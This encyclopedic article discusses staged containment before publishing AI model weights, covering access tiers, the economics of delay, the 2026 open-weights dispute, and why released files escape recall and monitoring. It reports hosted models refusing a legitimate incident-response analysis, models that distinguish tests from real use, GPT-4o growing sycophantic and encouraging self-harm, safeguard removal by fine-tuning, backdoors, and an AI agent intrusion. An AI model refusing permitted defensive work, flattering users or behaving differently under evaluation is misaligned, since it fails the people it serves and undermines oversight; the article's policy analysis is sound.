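# Staged containment before the release of powerful AI model weights

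## Model weights, kinds of access and the stage before release

Staged containment is an approach to publishing AI models in which a developer keeps a finished model on secured machines, tests and changes it there, and only then widens access in steps. The last step, which is optional, is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. This step cannot be undone, because a developer can shut down a website but cannot recall copies that people have already saved. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about whether a stage before release lowers the risk enough to justify the delay, and whether the law should require one.

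### Weights and what it takes to run them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and its weights (or parameters) are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, a program adjusts these numbers over very many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The weights therefore hold what the model has learned, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains in its report on models with widely available weights. Someone who has the weights and a short program to load them can run the model without the training data or code. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the training data and code are public.

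A model's weights are stored as a set of large files. The AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, an open-weight model with 276 billion weights, on 30 July 2026, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The original files take up 531.9 gigabytes. ToPo-ToPo, a user of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, then made a smaller version for Apple computers, *Inkling-Small-mlx-2bit*, by storing each number less precisely, at about 2.5 bits instead of 16. This version takes up 77 gibibytes, less than a sixth of the original size.

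The other requirement is hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of the hardware needed to run two of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025. In a reduced-precision form, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At full precision, the cost rose to about $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of processors. People without that money can rent machines by the hour, and small models derived from DeepSeek's can run on a personal computer. The paper also separates *availability*, which is whether someone may have the file, from *accessibility*, which is whether they can do anything with it. The distinction matters for risk because many casual users cannot run a very large model even after it is published. But the developer does not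 control the hardware cost, and other people can lower it, as the compressed Inkling-Small illustrates.

### Hosted access and downloads

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface (API) and receive only the model's answers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains how this differs from a download by describing a weights file as both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. Hosting lets people use the tool without giving them the information, while a download gives them both.

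Shevlane argues for hosting partly because withholding part of a model's release failed to separate good uses from bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction, while others could not use it at all. A host can try to separate good uses from bad ones with rules. OpenAI treated some uses of its GPT-3 models as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could watch the traffic and block accounts.

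NTIA expects three changes once the weights are public. Users can customise the model, including by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data at far less cost than building a model from scratch. The developer can no longer see what users do or cut off their access. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to an outside company. Running the model locally keeps those records private, but it also prevents the developer from seeing when someone removes the model's refusals.

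Hosting has drawbacks for users, who must accept surveillance of their requests and whose provider may alter the model without notice. It also does not stop all misuse. Some users prompt hosted models into giving forbidden answers, and NTIA notes that fine-tuning through an API can also strip out protections. Customers can also train their own model on the answers they receive. The host can still respond when it notices such misuse.

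### The ladder of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to models into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The top level also requires publishing data and code, which makes little difference to whether a developer can recall the weights. A seven-level scale that describes what the provider can see, change and withdraw at each level is more useful for judging whether the weights can be recalled.

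| Who has access | What the provider can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff only | All use on its own machines | The weights, the safeguards and the release plan | Everything |
| Vetted testers | Their requests, if they work on its machines; otherwise what they report | The same | Hosted accounts at once; a handed-over copy only by contract |
| Hosted use by a few | Requests and answers, tied to known users | The model, filters, rules and usage limits | Any account or ability, or the whole service |
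| Hosted use by all | The same, for many more and less familiar users | The same | The same |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also the users' training data and altered models | Also which alterations it allows | The original and the altered models |
| Download for approved users | Who applied, but not what they do with the file | Terms and files for later applicants | Later downloads; existing copies only by legal claim |
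| Public download | What users choose to make known | Later versions | Its own download page |

The provider's control over a model drops sharply between hosted fine-tuning and the first download. Until then, the provider holds the only copy unless it has given one to a tester or someone has stolen one. Testers' access varies. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that when OpenAI let outside researchers study its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some partners received the model under a legal agreement and others sampled from it through a secure interface. Shevlane proposes a way for researchers to study a model in depth without receiving a copy. They would upload their analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return only the results.

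Hosted fine-tuning applies the same idea to customisation. The user supplies data and can use the changed model, while the developer can vet the change for safety. Shevlane thought such arrangements could recover some of the benefits of open-source software.

Requiring approval before a download offers much weaker protection, because a recipient can share a screen, lend a password or pass the file on. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, though she grants that it still creates a barrier. A public download removes that barrier. An independent operator hosts a mirror of the weights of Inkling, the larger counterpart of Inkling-Small, on Hugging Face under the title *Inkling*, and adds no restrictions to the original licence. The mirror would remain if Thinking Machines deleted its own page.

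The lower rungs also leave the decisions with the developer, and Solaiman treats this concentration of power as a main argument for openness. Shevlane answers that a download lets each user use a model freely but gives them no say over how others use it. He argues that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for hosted access, which would spread power more than publishing the files does. Without such bodies, a company with a commercial interest in selling access decides who gets it.

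### Stage, steps and gate

A *containment stage* is a period before release in which the weights stay on secured machines while people test and change the model. A *staged release* widens access in steps, with a decision before each one. A *release gate* is a stated condition that the model must meet before the next step, and it must be able to stop the release. Developers can combine these or adopt one without the others. For example, a company would have a containment stage but no gate if it kept a model on secured machines for three months and then published it on the announced day regardless of the test results.

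Published definitions of staged release do not always include the gate. Solaiman describes staged release as spread over "a predetermined amount of time", and a predetermined schedule can finish without anyone making a decision. NTIA comes closer by saying that one purpose of staging is to let risks at one step become apparent before access widens. A delay has some value by itself because outsiders can use the time to prepare, but if no finding can change the outcome, it only postpones the release of the same model.

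The opposite failure is a gate without containment. In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The company could then no longer use anything it learned from the hosted period to decide whether to publish them. A gate therefore works only if the weights are secured against theft and careless sharing.

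Someone must also decide whether the condition is met. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, recommended outside audits during a staged release and suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. It reasoned that auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and that a developer that picks its own testers may miss uses that other people would have found.

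### How "staged release" changed its meaning

The term "staged release" became known through GPT-2, where it meant publishing successively larger models, which is not what most people mean by it now. OpenAI trained the model in four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. The company worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media, and it expected larger versions to write more convincingly. Solaiman and colleagues explain that the intervals allowed time for risk analysis and that findings from smaller models informed decisions about larger ones. Each step published a different set of weights and was irreversible.

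Shevlane objected that model size is a crude control. The small versions of GPT-2 were worse at producing disinformation because they were worse at nearly everything, and users were free to modify them. He classed the release as selective disclosure of information rather than structured access, his term for controlled use at arm's length.

In the newer sense, one model passes through several kinds of access. Stable Diffusion, for example, was meant to move from hosted use to download. This lets a developer observe how people use the same model it may later publish, whereas under the 2019 method it observed use of a weaker model and guessed how people would use a stronger one. The developer can also reverse every step before the download. However, hosted use does not fully show how people will use the downloaded model, because the hosted service's filters and monitoring disappear with the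 download.

Developers also no longer always release smaller models before larger ones. On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines published the full weights of its 975-billion-parameter model, described in *Inkling* (2026). According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company only previewed the much smaller Inkling-Small that day and planned to release its weights after testing.

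Companies that never publish weights also use the term "staged release", but without an exact definition. It can mean releasing a model to a small group of users first, or starting with a version without fine-tuning or without the added software that lets a model carry out long tasks. Readers therefore learn little from a promise of staged release until the developer names the steps and what it will check between them.

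### A current proposal

Thinking Machines, a company that publishes model weights, describes a staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, dated 31 July 2026. A release can begin with API access for a limited group, widen to monitored public use and eventually reach open weights. The company places hosted fine-tuning between API access and downloadable weights. On services like its own product, Tinker, users bring their own data and training methods while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The company says this captures most of the benefits of openness. Hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than plain API access, but it is less risky than a download because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

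Each kind of early access in the proposal has its own purpose. Defenders who receive the model first can find and patch weaknesses in their systems. The precedent is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early use of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Vetted defenders with fine-tuning access can build tools that detect and block attacks. Vetted safety researchers would get "white-box" access to examine the model's internal workings. The public would use the model under monitoring before the weights can be downloaded, so that the company can study patterns of misuse while it can still act on them. Thinking Machines adds that the stages must move fast because defensive lessons from a model lose their value as newer models overtake it.

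The company's rule is to choose at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. It does not treat the sequence as fixed or bound to end in publication, and it allows that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve. The July post sets out the stages, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one to the next, how to weigh uncertainty, which changes in a model should halt progress, or how to measure whether society is ready. It has promised a fuller framework with stop conditions.

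The company's next release followed the sequence quickly. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines offered a 594-billion-parameter model on Tinker with closed weights and did not let users download the versions they trained there (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It intended to publish the full weights the following week, after outside testers had completed their safety tests. The company therefore named a publication week before it had the results. Its wording left room to stop, but its stated condition was that the tests be complete, which could be met whatever they found.

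## The argument for a stage before release

The case for a containment stage rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release.
2. A stage before release yields information about what the model can do, repairs to the model, or preparation by the people it could harm.
3. The information, repairs or preparation avert some harm that an immediate release would have caused.
4. Waiting costs less than it saves.
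5. The gate can in fact stop a release.

If all five hold, a developer does better to wait than to publish at once. A weaker version of the argument drops the gate and relies only on the time outsiders gain to prepare.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists thinking about land and wildlife worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its expected net benefit, so an efficient policy restricts the activity to some degree. Henry (1974) also developed the idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Economists now use the term *quasi-option value* for the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until one has learned more.

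The OECD textbook chapter *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. Nobody yet knows whether the forest contains anything valuable, such as useful genetic material. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it does not, while clearing it later is worth 140 in both cases. An owner who waits to find out can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. An owner who commits to preservation at the start gets only 60 in the second case, and one who clears the forest at the start can never get the 320. On these figures, waiting has a higher expected value than either commitment.

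*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives a short condition for when it is better to wait. Suppose a project brings a sure gain this year, and either a further gain or a loss next year. Someone who waits gives up this year's gain but can cancel the project if they learn it would bring a loss. Waiting is better when the chance of the loss, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain given up.

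The theory suits model weights well because a developer either publishes a given file or does not. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) states that the 1974 results hold for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in a straight line. Later economists disputed whether the results extend to choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. The paper argues that they mostly do, but applying the theory to the publication of weights does not depend on the answer.

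Irreversibility alone does not justify delaying a release. Arrow and Fisher wrote, in a passage quoted by Fisher and Hanemann, that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, which are then weighed against its costs. The OECD chapter adds that delay gains nothing if no one can learn from it. A developer therefore gains no option value by withholding a model without testing it.

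The case for waiting also weakens when people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning" and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company must drill to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. The company can start with a few exploratory wells, so the case for waiting also depends on how much development is needed to learn something. An AI developer can find out on its own machines how easily someone could strip out a model's refusals, but it cannot observe there what thousands of strangers would build with the weights. OpenAI's early releases of GPT-2 resembled exploratory drilling because they made only weaker models public.

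Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up during a delay is irreversible too. Similarly, a hospital whose records are stolen because its security staff lacked a better model cannot get them back when the model is released.

### What a stage is worth

The same reasoning gives a formula for releasing model weights. Suppose a developer does not know whether its finished model is dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is, B the benefit of releasing it, and L the harm from releasing it if it is dangerous. Releasing the weights immediately brings B for certain and causes harm L with probability p, so the expected value is B − p·L.

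A stage with a gate changes the outcome in two situations. If the model is dangerous, the tests catch it with probability s, and the developer keeps the weights. This avoids L but gives up B, a net saving of L − B. If the model is harmless, the tests wrongly flag it with probability f, the false-alarm rate, and users lose B for nothing. The delay costs D whatever the tests find. The value of the stage over immediate release is therefore:

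p·s·(L − B) − (1 − p)·f·B − D

If the tests never err, s is 1 and f is 0, which leaves p·(L − B) − D. This is Fisher and Hanemann's condition in different notation, where p·(L − B) is the chance of a loss times its size and D is what one gives up by waiting.

The figures in the table are invented and in arbitrary units. They are based on a 2% chance that the model is dangerous (p = 0.02), a harm of 5,000 (L), a benefit of 100 (B), a false-alarm rate of 10% in the rows with a gate (f = 0.1), and a loss from delay of 5 (D).

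| What the stage does | Harm avoided, net of lost benefit | Benefit lost to false alarms | Cost of delay | Value of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 60% of dangerous models, and the gate holds | 58.8 | 9.8 | 5 | +44 |
| Tests catch 10% of dangerous models, and the gate holds | 9.8 | 9.8 | 5 | −5 |
| The weights go out regardless, and preparation cuts the harm by 10% | 10 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
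| The weights go out regardless, and nobody prepares | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

When the tests catch only 10% of dangerous models, they flag harmless models just as often, so blocking flagged models is no better than blocking models at random. On these figures, the gains and losses from random blocking happen to cancel out, and the developer has delayed release without learning anything about the model.

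With everything else fixed, the stage is worthwhile if the tests catch at least about 15% of dangerous models. With a catch rate of 60%, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is above about half a percent, and it would still be worthwhile if the loss from the delay were 48, almost half the benefit of the release. The result also depends heavily on L, the assumed harm. If L were 500 instead of 5,000, the stage would produce a loss of 10 instead of a gain of 44 with the same tests. Two people who agree about how good the tests are can therefore still disagree about the stage if one expects a dangerous model to cause a catastrophe and the other expects it to cause ordinary crime.

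Nobody knows the real value of s, and it may be falling. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

The formula understates the value of a stage in two ways. It treats a false alarm as the loss of the entire benefit, although a developer that wrongly holds a model back can test it again and publish it later. It also leaves out repairs that make a dangerous model fit to publish. However, L should include only the harm that this release adds, which is smaller if comparable models are already available.

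When nothing can stop the release, the stage is worth p·c·L − D, where c is the share of the harm that preparation removes. On the invented figures, preparation must remove more than 5% of the harm to justify the delay. Whether it can do so depends on how fast defenders work compared with attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that a typical defender who receives a model early puts protection in place before attackers find an equivalent model elsewhere and before the public release:

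μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)·τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish (a rate of 0.5 a year means two years on average), λ is the rate at which attackers find an equivalent, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine, because attackers usually find an equivalent before defenders finish. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the rates in Commey's illustrative baseline, the formula gives about 70% for a one-year head start and 42% for three months. The length of a stage is therefore a poor guide to its value unless one also knows how quickly defenders can use it. Commey recommends tying the head start to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than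 to a fixed period.

### What delay costs users and defenders

The premise that the benefits of waiting outweigh the harms came under public dispute in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Companies that build or use open-weight models responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some hesitation, OpenAI, according to programmer Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

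The signatories accept that a release is irreversible but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on a downloaded model without training their own or paying largest-model prices for every task. Customers do not depend on one supplier, and competition among many developers lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI.

Their security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. They add that closed models can also fail or be stolen, and that outsiders cannot examine them for faults. If most of the economy relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect everyone. With open weights, many independent teams can look for flaws and develop safeguards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports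 the letter's conclusion, on the grounds that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure and that domestic rules that penalise them would hand leadership to other countries.

Most of these benefits depend on eventual publication, which a stage delays but does not forbid. If the stage ends in release, the loss is the use people would have made of the model in the meantime. That loss can be considerable, because models become outdated quickly. Commey reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every open-weight developer added a three-month stage and closed models kept their pace, that gap would grow to seven to ten months. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a standard that is hard to reconcile with a gate meant to act before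 any harm has occurred.

Defenders could point to a recent attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure. The system entered through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, the security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models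 that refused.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This let the team finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

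The incident shows that hosted access can fail a legitimate user when they most need it. It is weaker evidence that a stage before release would do harm, because GLM-5.2 was already public. A rule delaying the next open-weight model by two months would still have left the team with GLM-5.2. It would have hurt the investigation only if the team had needed abilities that no published model yet had. Commey suggests two ways to meet the same need without a public release. An organisation could keep a vetted model on its own machines, or a provider could offer an emergency mode with fewer restrictions for responders whose identity it has checked. Both have to be arranged beforehand, and small organisations are the least likely to have done so.

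The lesson is also less simple because, as Commey recounts, OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to its own unreleased research model, which it was running with reduced safeguards to evaluate hacking skills. Keeping that model's weights unpublished did not prevent the harm, which arose from the kind of testing that a containment stage requires. The cost of delay, D, should therefore include the danger from testing a model's hacking skills without isolating it properly.

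### Whether openness favours defenders

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, Axios reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that he had never supported a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control.

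Amodei rejects their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing Covid-19 vaccines. He wants to require developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

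Amodei offers his biological example as a worry and does not claim to have measured the imbalance. But the difference in speed is plausible, because a software company can send users a patch within days, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it. A few months of early access may let defenders repair software before the weights come out, so a stage could reduce cyberattacks even without a gate. The same few months would do little to prepare a population for a new virus, so a short stage would help there mainly by revealing the dangerous ability in time to stop or change the release.

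The signatories' security argument is about software, so the two sides are partly discussing different dangers. Even for software, whether withholding a model improves security depends on who can get a comparable one without the release. A state agency or an organised criminal group may steal weights, buy access to a hosted model through an intermediary, or train its own model on the hosted model's answers. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually cannot. Commey shows that if such attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model lets the attackers use a comparable one for longer than the defenders can. In that case, if the model would be equally useful to both groups, releasing it helps the defenders more.

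The result reverses if defenders have better access than attackers. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find a substitute after eight months on average and attackers after five years. One year on, a release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders. Unskilled attackers are a further problem for advocates of release. They have almost no other way to obtain a strong model, so a release that helps a small hospital can also give them nearly the model's full capability.

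Commey then models these effects together with the wider benefits of access and the harm from irreversible losses. The model compares four policies: continued control of the weights, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards does best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. Wider ranges raise the share for continued control to 32.3%, almost level with publication with safeguards. Continued control also does better when more casual misuse is assumed, coming first in 2.5% of the combinations with the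 least misuse and 38.2% of those with the most.

The exercise does not justify a general assumption that openness protects defenders or that it helps attackers. Settling the question would take measurements that do not yet exist, including how long attackers and defenders each need to find a substitute and how often early access leads to working protection. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question, but tests of what a model can do cannot measure how quickly hospitals will install patches.

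Commercial interests make the parties' estimates less reliable. A company that sells hosted access profits when competing weights stay unpublished, and it does not bear the losses of defenders who lack those weights. A company that gains customers when its open model becomes a standard does not bear the harm from crimes others commit with it. Commey concludes that a developer's own ranking of the options is a poor guide to what is best for society.

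### How much evidence should stop a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, accepts that release is effectively irreversible. In his essay *Responsibility follows control*, he nevertheless argues that a government should block publication only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or website. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary misuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, although he expected one to do so in time.

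Buytaert prefers to regulate each party for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release decisions, websites that distribute models for the integrity of the files, companies that build products for what the model is allowed to do in them, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars and drivers need licences. He once favoured a regulator modelled on the one that approves medicines, but he now thinks this unsuitable because a general-purpose model has far more intended uses than a medicine. He also fears that rules only the largest laboratories can meet would protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer.

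Buytaert's standard applies to governments that prohibit a release, and it leaves developers free to hold a model back while they test it. It may even require them to, because a block can't achieve anything if evidence about what the model makes easier first arrives after publication. A stage before release is the obvious time to collect that evidence, so Buytaert and those who would block releases more readily disagree about how strong it must be before someone acts on it.

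Demanding stronger evidence of danger reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous models through. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strict standard cuts the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% and the share of dangerous models caught from 60% to 30%. With a harm of 5,000, the value of the stage falls from 44 to about 23, so the looser standard is better. With a harm of 1,000, the stage is not worth the delay under either standard, but it loses about 0.6 under the strict one and 4 under the looser one. A strict standard therefore makes more sense for moderate harms than for the catastrophic ones to which Buytaert applies it. To defend it for catastrophic harms, he has to rely on a very low chance that current models are dangerous, or on the damage that governments and dominant companies could do with the power to block releases.

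Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. With published weights, a mistaken release is harder to correct than an unnecessary hold, because a developer can lift a hold the next day but cannot reverse a release. This favours a temporary hold when the evidence is unclear. The case for a hold weakens the longer it lasts, and a hold with no date for a new decision affects users in the same way as a ban.

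## Properties of model files that defeat control

A hold on publication protects people only while the developer controls every copy of the weights. Most controls on dangerous goods rely on features of physical objects that computer files lack, such as being scarce or hard to move. Six properties of model files each undermine a different control.

| Property | Control it undermines |
|---|---|
| Copies are exact and cost almost nothing | Rationing a scarce supply |
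| One copy is as useful as a thousand | Limiting distribution to trusted people |
| Copies do not expire or send anything back to the developer | Recall, monitoring and compulsory repairs |
| Anyone who holds a copy can alter it | Trained refusals, filters and licence terms |
| Altered copies spread as easily as the original | Relying on how few people can remove a safeguard |
| Copies cross borders within hours | National rules |

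### Exact copies at almost no cost

Governments can control enriched uranium partly because it is hard to make and because anyone who gives some away has less left. Someone who gives away a model's weights still has the whole model. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai with strong hacking skills, can be copied quickly. Its weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August 2026, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai's model page there, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion weights. Most take up one byte each, so the files total about 750 gigabytes. They fit on a one-terabyte drive and take less than two hours to download at one gigabit per second. The recipient can use a checksum, a short code computed from the files, to confirm that the copy matches the original.

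By 6 September, nine days after the release, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads. Other users had published 37 compressed, or quantised, versions and three fine-tuned ones. Two days later the page's data record, *GLM-5.3* (2026), showed 442,064 downloads and no approval step before downloading. The download counts overstate the number of people with a copy, because Hugging Face counts requests for files and one organisation's machines may fetch the same model many times. But they also exclude copies people share by other routes.

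Developers sometimes release model weights through channels that nobody can shut down. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so an authority cannot stop its distribution by shutting one down.

Deleting 99% of the copies of a model only makes people search longer, because they can copy the remaining 1% until everyone is supplied again. Drugs can't be copied, so seizing 99% of a shipment removes 99% of the doses. A developer that gives copies of a model to a few trusted people depends on all of them to keep the files secure, because one leaked copy is enough to supply everyone.

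### Recall, monitoring and repair

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived by letter at 5.21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The same day, the company announced that to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer.

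Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the company disagreed that so narrow a flaw should lead to withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The withdrawal was reversible, and in July Fable was among the hosted models that refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack log.

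Customers who had done nothing wrong lost the model overnight. The signatories of the July open letter want to avoid this kind of dependence on one supplier. But the order worked. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, existing copies would have kept running even after it deleted its own download page.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast using two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o made it excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

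Flaws are also harder to fix in released models. A host can correct a fault for all users at once, but people who run their own copies must choose to install the correction. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, that if many products rely on the same few open models, one uncorrected flaw can make them fail together. The users a developer worries about most have the least reason to update. For example, a criminal will keep an old version that helps with an attack if the new one refuses.

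A developer cannot enforce an expiry date on released weights. Weights are only numbers, so any check on the date or the user's identity has to be in the program that loads them, and the user can write or download a different program. Microsoft withheld the decoding code for DialoGPT, but other people wrote their own.

Monitoring also ends once a model is downloaded. A host can mark its model's text or images as machine-made, for example with a statistical pattern called a watermark. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can switch the marking off or train it away. Researchers are also developing fingerprints, signals inside the weights that could link an altered model to its source, but Tse and colleagues report that these are harder to preserve once the weights are public.

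Once model weights are released, developers have to rely on indirect evidence of misuse. They can study abuse of similar hosted models, examine altered versions that people publish openly, and share incident reports. These methods can show that a kind of misuse exists, but they don't let anyone cut off the responsible person's access to the model.

### Altered copies

A hosted model's safeguards usually include filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but a user can run the model without them. Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, though further training often removes them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal burdensome.

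Even a burdensome process offers limited protection, because only one person has to complete it. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users run it as they find it, perhaps with published tricks for getting around refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced groups have expertise and computing power comparable to the original developer's. If a professional team removes the refusals and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it.

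Suppose one downloader in 10,000 has both the skill and the wish to strip a model's safeguards. Among 100,000 downloaders, there would be about ten such people. If stripping were hard enough that only one in a million qualified, a public stripped version would be unlikely. Cutting the number from ten to two would change little for ordinary users, because either of the two could still publish a stripped version. A developer therefore learns more from the effort that the most capable likely attacker would need than from the effort that would stop an average one.

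Altered models are already common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The figures for GLM-5.3 do not show how often people have altered it for such purposes, because the quantised versions mainly help people run it on smaller machines and a fine-tuned version may have a harmless purpose.

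Further training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the data and purpose are ordinary. An open model may pass through several parties before it reaches a user, and any of them could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. The original developer's tests would not reveal changes made later.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after further training. A company that hosts a model can judge it with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. The same measured ability may therefore be acceptable in a hosted model but too dangerous in a published one.

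A licence cannot replace control over the copies of a model. KIberblick notes that GLM-5.3 does not use the permissive MIT licence. Its licence requires some companies that offer the model as a service to pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set threshold, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). This requirement can influence a large hosting company, which is identifiable and has a bank account and customers, but it has little effect on a fraudster who runs the model privately and is already breaking the law.

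### Copies across borders

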